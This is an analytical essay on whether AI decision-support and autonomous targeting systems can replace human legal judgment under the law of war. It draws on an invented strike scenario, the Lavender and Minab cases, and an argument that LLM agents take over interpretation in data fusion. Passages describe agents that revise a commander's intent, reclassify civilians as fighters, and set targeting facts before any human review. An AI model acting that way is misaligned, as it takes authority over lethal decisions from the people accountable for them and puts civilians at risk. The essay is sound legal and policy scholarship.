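# Machine judgment in place of human legal judgment in war

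## What the law of war asks a person to decide

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The treaty bound 169 states as of April 2010, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) edition of the *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Israel are not parties, but according to the ICRC's casebook, customary law has parallel rules on attacks, which apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

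Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 there was little reason to doubt that they would be people. Every attack requires a legal judgment, in which someone applies a legal standard to the facts and takes responsibility for the result. AI systems now propose or select targets faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, often by reasoning that people cannot trace. The question is whether the output of such a system may replace the person's legal judgment. "Machine judgment" here means output used in that way, whether or not it is really a judgment. Lawyers also dispute whether the law requires a human to make the judgment at all.

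### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. Its commander can switch it off, but the entry counts it as autonomous because it selects its own targets. The entry also counts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors as autonomous, since a person may be able to intervene but far too slowly to keep up with the machine.

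A decision-support system has no trigger. It gathers information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a person, and that person formally decides.

States have spent years negotiating which weapons count as autonomous, in a Group of Governmental Experts that works by consensus under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system can still count as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of the target. According to the United Nations transcript of a session in September 2026, this also holds where people fix a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A drone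 sent to destroy any tank in a valley is autonomous, even though a person chose the type of target and the area. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a preparatory committee, according to another United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister put the number of agreeing states at 128, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description does not itself ban any weapon, because the group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

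In principle, a person using decision-support software decides on each target, while nobody does once an autonomous weapon is activated. How much this difference matters depends on what the person does before approving a target. An officer who approves every proposal without reading it has left the choice of targets to the software, as they would with an autonomous weapon.

### Distinction

Article 48 obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A building or vehicle is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

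Part of this decision is factual: what stands at these coordinates, who uses it today, and for what purpose. A person can answer these questions, correctly or not, from an aerial photograph or an intercepted call. Whether the contribution is "effective" and the advantage "definite" is a matter of evaluation, which a photograph cannot settle, though the evaluation is often easy, as with a tank.

A broadcasting station's mast and studio may look identical whether or not the station is a military objective. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, considered when an attacker may strike the media. A station is a military objective if it forms part of the army's command and communications network, but not if it only drums up support for the war. The committee also found loose categories such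 as "government ministries" among NATO's targets. It wrote that "a general label is insufficient" and insisted that each target must meet the legal criteria.

People raise the same difficulty. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICTY's *Judgement and Opinion* (2003) in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried for the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, defined this as acts of war whose nature or purpose makes them likely to do actual harm to enemy troops or equipment. Clothing, activity, age and sex may all serve as evidence of who is a civilian. An analyst can establish that a man drove a truck to the front. Whether driving it was a direct part in hostilities is a further step. (Separate rules cover cases of doubt.)

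### Proportionality

An attack can be lawful even if it kills civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack only where the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A contribution to EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on the rule explains that it covers only incidental harm, meaning harm that arises in the course of an attack on a military objective, and that it compares the harm and advantage of that specific attack. An attack aimed at civilians is therefore unlawful however large the military advantage. The Galić judges refused to read any exception for military necessity into the prohibition on attacking civilians.

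The factual part consists of predictions about how many people will be within range of the blast, how many of them will die, and what the enemy will be unable to do afterwards. These predictions may be very uncertain, but later events can prove them wrong, which is not true of the judgment that seven deaths were excessive for the sake of destroying a bridge.

### Precautions

Under Article 57, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances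 do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The facts here concern the available options, such as which weapons are in range, what the sensors can still find out, and how long the target will stay where it is. The evaluation lies in deciding what is "feasible", a word the Protocol leaves undefined. Another hour of surveillance is nearly always possible, but waiting nearly always has some drawback. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, nevertheless regards these rules as clear standards of conduct. He thinks the wording is flexible because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable in war.

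The duty continues after the order to attack. A speaker at the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) described it as continuous, usually up to the attack and sometimes during it. It falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but the speaker saw no basis for this in the text.

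On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the ICTY prosecutor estimated that the person guiding the bomb had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died. The committee thought the bridge was a legitimate objective and saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb, but its members could not agree about the second.

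### The reasonable commander, and why "excessive" has no formula

Commanders may weigh the same attack differently, and the standard test for reviewing their decisions comes from the ICTY's judgment in Galić. A commander must first verify that the target is military, and only then consider whether the expected harm is excessive. A court reviewing the decision imagines "a reasonably well-informed person" in the commander's position, and considers whether that person, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

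Sincerity does not excuse a commander who ignored available reports, because the test is what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. It also concerns what could be expected before the attack, so an attack that kills nobody can be unlawful and one that kills many can be lawful. The ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), cites the treaty's words "expected" and "anticipated", and Germany's declaration that one must judge the decision on the information available at the time and not with hindsight. In one of the shelling incidents, half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

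The committee on the NATO bombing had earlier proposed a slightly different standard, that of the "reasonable military commander". It doubted that human rights lawyers and experienced combat commanders would weigh civilian injury against military advantage in the same way. It also did not expect commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories to agree in close cases. It was confident about clear cases, such as that an attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because the people in it knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby.

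One could try to write the rule as an inequality. Let *H* be the expected civilian harm and *A* the anticipated military advantage. An attack would then be lawful as long as

*H* ≤ *k* × *A*

where *k* is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. All three terms cause trouble. *H* has to put deaths, injuries and damaged buildings into one sum, and the committee listed what to include in the sum, and over what time and area, among its unresolved questions. *A* has no unit at all. As for *k*, no treaty or court has fixed it. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) puts the problem concretely: may an attacker accept five civilian deaths for a mid-level commander, or ten, or twenty? Its author thinks a generally applicable quota impossible, though some military manuals do offer maximum ratios. Such a ratio can bind an officer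 as an order. It cannot settle the law, since a strike well under the ceiling is still excessive if it achieves next to nothing.

Experts do not seem to share even an unspoken sense of *k*. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens about the legitimate collateral damage in two wartime scenarios. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded to the factors that ought to matter and understood the principle in the abstract, but they still did not converge on the cases. The Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the American ones. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Sulitzeanu-Kenan said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

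The study makes it hard to believe that a hidden formula underlies the close cases. It does not refute the committee's belief that some cases are clear, because it used only two hypothetical scenarios, and people who name different numbers may still agree that a given strike is outrageous.

### An invented case: 240 strikes in an hour

In this invented case, a commander is preparing to send 900 soldiers across a river at dawn the next day. Between nine and ten in the morning, her headquarters' AI decision-support system proposes 240 strikes, each with an estimate of civilian deaths and a score from 0 to 100 for military value. No strike goes ahead until she approves it. She has two legal advisers, who each need ten minutes to review a strike properly, so together they can review twelve in that hour.

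In one of the 240, the target is a vehicle workshop at the edge of a town where, according to the system, the enemy is repairing two rocket launchers. The launchers belong to a battery of six that can reach the crossing. The system proposes dropping a heavy bomb at 14:00, estimates 4.0 civilian deaths and scores the military value at 71.

Distinction comes first. A drone filmed one launcher entering the workshop at 08:20. The evidence for the second launcher is weaker, an intercepted phone call, and the adviser wants to know whether anyone has seen either vehicle since. If the launchers are there, the evaluation is easy, because the building's present use contributes to military action and destroying it with the launchers inside offers a definite advantage. If they have left, the building is a workshop that once repaired military vehicles, and the answer is much less obvious.

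Next, the adviser checks how the system reached its figure of 4.0 expected civilian deaths. Ten people are likely to be at home in the house next door, each with a 30 percent chance of dying, which makes 3.0. Five passers-by at 20 percent each add 1.0. The system has left out three local civilians who work inside the building as mechanics and would almost certainly die, as if they were fighters. Under the Galić definition, repairing a launcher behind the lines is probably not taking a direct part in hostilities, since the repair itself harms nobody, so the adviser counts them. Another lawyer might argue that putting a launcher back into action is close enough to firing it. The 4.0 looked like a plain estimate, but it depended on the answer to this legal question.

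Then come the alternatives that Article 57 requires her to consider. The figures for deaths assume that the strike goes ahead.

| Option | Expected deaths without the mechanics | Expected deaths with the mechanics | Chance of destroying both launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomb, 14:00 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 90% |
| Light bomb, 14:00 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Heavy bomb, 03:00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 45% |

At three in the morning the street is empty and the mechanics have gone home, but twenty people are asleep next door, and there is only an even chance that the launchers are still in the workshop. The heavy bomb does less harm by day than by night if the mechanics are not counted, and more if they are. The table does not show whether the light bomb is a feasible precaution or just a worse attack. The adviser should also check whether attacking another target, such as an ammunition store in open country,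 would protect the crossing about as well, because Article 57 would then require the commander to choose that target instead. Such a target may be among the other 239 proposals.

Suppose she settles on the heavy bomb at 14:00, with seven expected deaths. The advantage is that a third of the battery cannot fire on 900 soldiers in the open. One reasonable commander approves. She thinks seven deaths are grave, but the crossing is the most dangerous hour of the campaign and every launcher out of action will save some of her soldiers. Another reasonable commander refuses. He points out that nobody knows whether the repairs will be finished by dawn, that four launchers can fire in any case, and that seven deaths are too many for thinning a barrage. He would use the light bomb and accept the greater risk to his own troops. The two have read the same file and accept the same figures, but they differ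 on how much the advantage is worth and on how far a commander must expose her own forces to spare civilians, another question the committee left unresolved. The score of 71 does not help them, because any such score already reflects somebody's answer to these questions or an accident of the training data.

Both decisions are probably lawful. Under a literal reading of the Galić test, the first commander's decision would be unlawful, because the second commander, a reasonable person, did expect excessive casualties. But that reading is probably too strict, since the committee allowed for argument in close cases and the judges themselves relied on an attack whose expected harm was *clearly* excessive. This latitude has limits. Both commanders would have to refuse if there were a full school next door and eighty expected deaths, and both could approve if the street were evacuated, the house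 empty and the mechanics at lunch.

The decision remains open after approval at ten o'clock. If the drone's camera shows a bus letting children off beside the workshop at 13:55, the estimate of seven is out of date. Someone has five minutes to weigh the strike again, and must call it off if the expected harm has become excessive.

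## Establishing whether human legal judgment has become impossible

A commander who approves 240 strikes in an hour has not judged them, but human judgment might have been possible with more advisers, more time or fewer targets. Anyone who argues that a machine must judge because people cannot should therefore show that people cannot, and that the army did not cause this itself. The second condition is needed because an army could otherwise justify automation by understaffing its headquarters.

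"Impossible" can refer to four different conditions. There may be too little time for even one decision. There may be time for one decision but not for the hundreds that arrive together. The machine may reach its output by reasoning that nobody can follow. Or the machine may have already interpreted the evidence, so that the important questions are settled before a person sees the case. These conditions often occur together, but they have different causes and remedies. For example, adding staff does not make the machine's reasoning easier to follow.

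### Too little time

In air defence, the speed of the enemy's attack limits how long soldiers have to decide. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April the Patriot system wrongly classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its operators shot the aircraft down and killed the pilot.

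The threat of a missile left the crew only a minute to decide, which was too short to consult a lawyer, however many were available. But much of what went wrong with the Tornado dated from before that minute, and the army was responsible for how well the crew were prepared. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat that Iraq posed. The crew's training had neglected false alarms, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy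 missile attack, but over Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Some attacks are too heavy for anyone to spend ten minutes on each incoming weapon. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, US Army investigators described the Iranian assault on American bases in the opening hours of the 2026 war as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. The defenders intercepted most of the weapons, but a drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The drone had gone undetected, so a quicker decision would not have saved them.

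The legal question in air defence is also usually easy. An incoming missile is plainly military and carries no civilians, though its debris may fall on some. It is harder to tell whether the object is a missile, and the Patriot shootings suggest that both people and software can get this wrong under pressure.

Attacks on buildings rarely leave so little time. The person guiding the bomb towards the Serbian railway bridge in 1999 had less than eight seconds to react to the train, but NATO had chosen the bridge as a target beforehand. Attacks on mobile targets fall in between. The enemy may keep the launchers in the invented workshop for hours or move them out in ten minutes.

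### Too many decisions

To a person at a screen, a shortage of time and an excess of decisions may feel the same. The arithmetic is different. Let *n* be the number of proposals, *r* the minutes that a proper review takes, *m* the number of reviewers and *T* the minutes available. The reviewers can cover everything only if

*n* × *r* ≤ *m* × *T*

In the invented case, the left side is 240 × 10 = 2,400 minutes of work and the right side is 2 × 60 = 120 minutes of available time. The two advisers can therefore review 12 proposals, or 5 percent. To cover all 240, each would have to review 120 in 60 minutes, or one every 30 seconds. An adviser could read in that time that the workshop strike has an estimate of 4.0 deaths and a score of 71, but would not have time to notice that the estimate leaves out three mechanics.

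For the Patriot crew, one proper review would have taken longer than the time available, so extra people would not have helped. Extra advisers would help the commander at the river. Forty could finish the work within the hour, and eight could finish it in five hours, by 14:00, when the workshop strike is due. The original two would need twenty hours and, working without sleep, would finish at about five the next morning.

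However many advisers the commander has, approving 240 attacks in an hour leaves her 15 seconds for each, so she would have to delegate some approvals to other officers. She can also decline some of the attacks, because IHL does not oblige her to make all 240. If she has only 12 reviewed and leaves the other targets alone, her soldiers will probably face more fire at the crossing. That danger is serious and may be a good reason to ask for more lawyers, but it does not mean that judgment was impossible.

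The best-known real dispute about such numbers concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in an article excerpted in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and the resulting list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names at one point. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man, although the army allegedly knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. The extract also says that officers had sweeping approval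 to adopt the lists, with no duty to examine the raw intelligence. Fortune could not verify these accounts because the sources were anonymous.

If the reports are accurate and one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 included 3,700 people by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch any women among them, but it would miss a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, which is one of the errors the sources describe. Such a check hardly counts as a quick version of the judgment that the principle of distinction requires, because it establishes only whether the target is male, not whether he is a fighter.

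The IDF (2024), Israel's military, rejects the claim that its systems select targets by themselves. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says a person's inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. Under its stated procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides on the strike. The procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The same rules apply to Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

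Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts and partly succeeds, since the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. An analyst who looks at a file for 20 seconds may formally have examined it. But the denial that any system predicts who is a militant contradicts the reported scores, and a description of procedures cannot resolve that. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems. The IDF's account gives no figures for how long its analysts take. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation, though it is specific and comes from someone who claims to have done the work.

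Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that Israel had no alternative. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that more than 22,000 targets had been struck by mid-December 2023, or roughly 320 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 54 hours a day, the work of seven people on eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes may be far too short where a man's status depends on months of intercepted calls, but even two hours each would take 81 people, which is still not many for a large army.

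Israel also largely set the pace itself. Ynetnews relays a report that the military used up its prepared targets within days and then adopted an "unproven" system that relied heavily on AI. An article carried by Progressive Hub reports that an author who advocated such technology described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An army has this bottleneck only if it wants to attack faster than its people can approve targets. Hamas did not force this pace on Israel in the way that an incoming missile forces a defender to decide within a minute, even if one thinks the attack of October 2023 justified it.

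The IDF has since shown that it can take longer to approve strikes. According to Ynetnews' *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*, it moved approval higher up the chain of command, so troops might have to wait even after identifying armed men. They kept the authority to act against immediate threats, where the enemy does determine how much time they have to decide.

### Reasoning that no one can follow

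More time and staff will not help people explain an output that nobody can trace. Davidovic (2025), in *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, imagines an officer who must decide whether to risk the life of someone who is 60 percent likely to be a civilian. If the officer knew what the figure was based on, she might find a way to reduce the danger to that person, and others could later judge whether she was justified in taking the risk.

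Still, a person does not need to follow the reasoning if she can check the conclusion another way. The adviser in the invented case can look for the launcher in the drone's footage without knowing how the software found the workshop. She can recalculate the 4.0 expected deaths from the number of people nearby and their chances of dying. But she cannot check the score of 71, because nothing she could look at would confirm or refute it. The same may be true of a score for how closely a man's habits resemble a militant's.

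But she can ignore the score of 71 and weigh the advantage herself, unless she lacks the time or the underlying evidence. Opacity alone therefore seems a weak reason to call human judgment impossible, but opacity matters a great deal when someone has 30 seconds and the screen shows only the score.

Language models complicate this because they can supply reasons on request. The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer can read such a draft in a minute and may find it useful, but it need not explain why the target was ranked highly. The lawyer learns how someone could justify the strike, but may still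 not know whether the draft omits anything.

An army chooses whether to buy software that its own officers cannot follow. The enemy puts only indirect pressure on that choice, since an opaque system may find launchers that a transparent one would miss. The army then has to decide how many missed launchers it will accept in exchange for being able to check the ones the system finds.

### Interpretation done before a person sees the case

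The most ambitious argument that human legal judgment has become impossible concerns the stage before anyone is asked to approve a strike. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) examines LLM agents, which are large language models that plan steps, use tools and act towards a goal with little human input. She concentrates on data fusion, which combines drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. She argues that the four features that make agents attractive for this work also leave human judgment with no effect on it.

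The first is initiative. People set the thresholds at which an ordinary system requires human input. An agent can instead send another sensor to look again, or proceed with lower confidence because tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time. Even if the code specifies when to consult a person, a language model may have to interpret that instruction.

Agents also interpret data. For example, a drone may show four vehicles where a patrol has reported "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. An older system might average the figures or discard one. An agent can infer that the discrepancy is significant and include that inference in the picture it gives the operator.

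If a commander tells a goal-seeking agent to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent divides the order into smaller goals and rearranges them as new radar tracks appear. It then pursues an interpretation of her intention that has been revised several times without her involvement.

An agent's memory makes the results harder to assess. The agent may raise the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can then produce different outputs, and she may be unable to tell whether the agent had relevant information or made a mistake.

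Davidovic thinks these features transfer "normative and epistemic authority" from people to the machine. She takes normative authority to be the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority to be the right and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices.

1. Whatever else human judgment is for, it must at least be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
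2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why an army strikes one target and not another.
3. If LLM agents do this work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the agents.
4. Therefore human judgment no longer explains and justifies the outcome in the required way.

Davidovic compares a commander who reasons over evidence selected by an agent to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out video footage that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's selection of facts is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic uses this analogy to answer the objection that a person still makes the final choice.

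This reply shows that a signature is not enough, but it does not quite show that the commander cannot judge, since the prosecutor could have asked whether there was an alibi. Commanders have also always relied on what their staff chose to show them. Davidovic could answer that with a human staff, somebody's judgment explains the outcome, even if it is the analyst's rather than the commander's, whereas with agents it may be nobody's. That seems right, but the complaint is then that no human interpreted the evidence, which could be true even if the commander weighed the strike with great care.

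Davidovic's conclusion is also too strong for proportionality. The two commanders in the invented case read the same file and reached opposite decisions about the workshop, so their judgment surely explains much of whether the bomb falls. Her argument is stronger for the facts in the file. The adviser could notice that the mechanics were missing because the system's estimate listed the people it did count. Suppose an agent had earlier classified the three men as fighters and reported only that enemy personnel were using the building. Reviewing the same file for ten hours instead of ten minutes would not reveal the problem, because somebody would have to go back to the footage to find out who the men were.

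It is hard to know how common this situation is. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management product from the defence company Anduril, but she acknowledges that there is no public evidence that it has an LLM agent at its core. She argues from what such agents are designed to do, and does not measure how often officers with agents miss something that officers without them would catch. Governments do intend to use them, and she quotes the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

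It is less clear whether anything forces armies to do this than it is with the number of strikes. No staff could watch thousands of sensor feeds, so an army that wants to use them all needs some machine filtering. But it can let machines filter out empty fields without also letting them decide that three men are fighters.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven had generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Many people suspected that AI had picked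 the school.

The clearest part of the record concerns a human failure. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which still listed the building as a military facility.

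AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled the target lists, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Bloomberg later reported, according to The Straits Times, that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). However, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, has maintained that humans keep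 the final authority over what to attack. The Pentagon had not published its own report as of October 2026.

None of this suggests that human judgment was impossible. The building had stood there for years, and Albergotti's sources expected reviewers to look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewing a thousand targets at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. At two hours per target, it would take 250 people. The United States also chose the day the war began. The Decoder relays a Wall Street Journal report that oversight mechanisms for human review were underfunded. An optional procedure existed for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

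Minab supports part of Davidovic's argument. The database listed the school as a military facility, which settled the question of distinction before any reviewer opened the file. This explains the deaths better than the identity of the final approver does. But people had entered that classification years before anyone could have given the task to an LLM agent, so the problem of reviewers relying on earlier interpretations evidently predates agents. Agents could make it worse, because they would interpret far more and might leave no analyst's note for an investigator to find. They could also help by comparing old and new images and flagging the playground.

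In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan describes an investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the killing of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Marijan fears that under time pressure human judgment becomes procedural, with people approving recommendations they have no real opportunity to question. The officials' acknowledgement that AI was involved in al-Rawi's case does not establish whether anyone had such an opportunity.

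### People who could check but do not

A person may have the time, the evidence and a system she can understand, and still accept whatever it recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias. From outside, it may look exactly as if legal judgment were impossible, because in both cases people approve recommendations quickly and almost never refuse them.

Horowitz and Kahn studied deference to machine advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and could change their first answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and a description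 of the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people deferred. If knowledge changes deference, an army can exert some control over it through training. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public and were not under fire.

Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulation identified targets as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. Participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. These were not trained soldiers either, so the results cannot be used to predict how often a targeting officer would do the same. They do show that a person can form her own judgment and then abandon it for no good reason.

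Some deference to machines is deliberate. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* quotes an Israeli soldier who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". If he was right about its accuracy, his deference may have been reasonable, and if not, it was a mistake. Either way, it does not show that he was unable to check.

### The prediction of combat too fast for people

The idea that war will become too fast for human decisions is older than the current systems. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), Thomas Adams predicted weapons so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct them. In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain used the term "hyperwar" for such conflict, with almost no human decisions. The same year, the analyst Elsa Kania reported that Chinese military thinkers expected a "battlefield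 singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought.

The argument behind these predictions is that competition will force both sides to remove people from decisions, because a side that waits for people to decide will lose to one that does not. This holds where a short delay is fatal, as in missile defence. It is much weaker for targets such as a headquarters or a bridge, which will still be there a few hours later.

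Recent wars give the prediction only limited support. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Faster software would not help much there with a vehicle it cannot recognise. In Gaza and the opening attack on Iran, the faster side largely set its own pace.

Israel and the United States could pause because their enemies had limited means of exploiting a delay. Two armies with equally fast targeting systems might not be able to, and neither the war in Gaza nor the one in Iran was between two such armies. The prediction that human legal judgment will become impossible may yet come true in a war of that kind, but it does not describe most of the strikes for which people now invoke it.

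The commander at the river could face both situations within a day. In the morning she has 240 proposals, two advisers and most of a day before the crossing, and she or her superiors could change nearly everything that prevents proper review. At dawn the next day, with 900 soldiers on the water, a surviving launcher fires from beside a block of flats. Radar locates it within seconds. The launcher can fire again almost at once and will have driven off in three minutes, but the adviser still needs ten minutes.

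## What the law requires when no one can judge an attack

By ten o'clock the two legal advisers have properly reviewed 12 of the 240 proposals. The commander can approve the other 228 based on the system's output, or she can hold off on attacking those targets until someone has reviewed them. The argument for approving them is that no person could have judged these attacks in time, so a machine may do it. But the same premise supports the opposite conclusion, that an attack nobody could judge must not go ahead.

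IHL does not entitle a commander to hit any particular target. Its rules on attacks are conditions that she must meet, and an attack that breaks a prohibition is not lawful just because she was short of time. The argument from impossibility therefore needs a further premise. Either the machine can meet the conditions on her behalf, or the conditions relax when people run out of time. The word "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I may seem to relax them:

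1. Article 57 obliges a commander to do only what is feasible to verify her targets.
2. It is not feasible for her staff to review another 228 strikes within the hour.
3. The system has already checked all of them.
4. Therefore she may attack on the strength of the system's check.

### What "feasible" can excuse

Three years after the Protocol, states defined "feasible" in another treaty, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. It says feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they read Additional Protocol I in much the same way. What is feasible therefore depends partly on the danger to the 900 soldiers and on the enemy's ability to move a target before anyone has finished checking it.

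Step 2 nevertheless assumes that the advisers have only an hour. Suppose that 90 of the 228 proposals concern tanks, guns and radars in open country, 100 concern buildings and ordinary vehicles that, according to the system, the enemy is using, and 38 concern individual people. An adviser needs less than ten minutes for a tank standing alone in a field. If each of the 90 takes one minute, the two advisers finish them by 10:45. The other 138 take 23 hours of work at ten minutes each, so the two would finish at about 10:15 that night, before the crossing. Some targets will have moved by then, and tired lawyers make mistakes. But the commander can hardly call a review infeasible when her own staff could complete most of it before her soldiers cross.

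The problem with step 4 would remain even with more time. Feasibility limits the duties to verify and to take precautions, but not the prohibitions on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm. A commander who does everything feasible to check whether a house is a command post has met her duty to verify, but she still may not bomb the house if she has no reasonable ground for thinking it is one.

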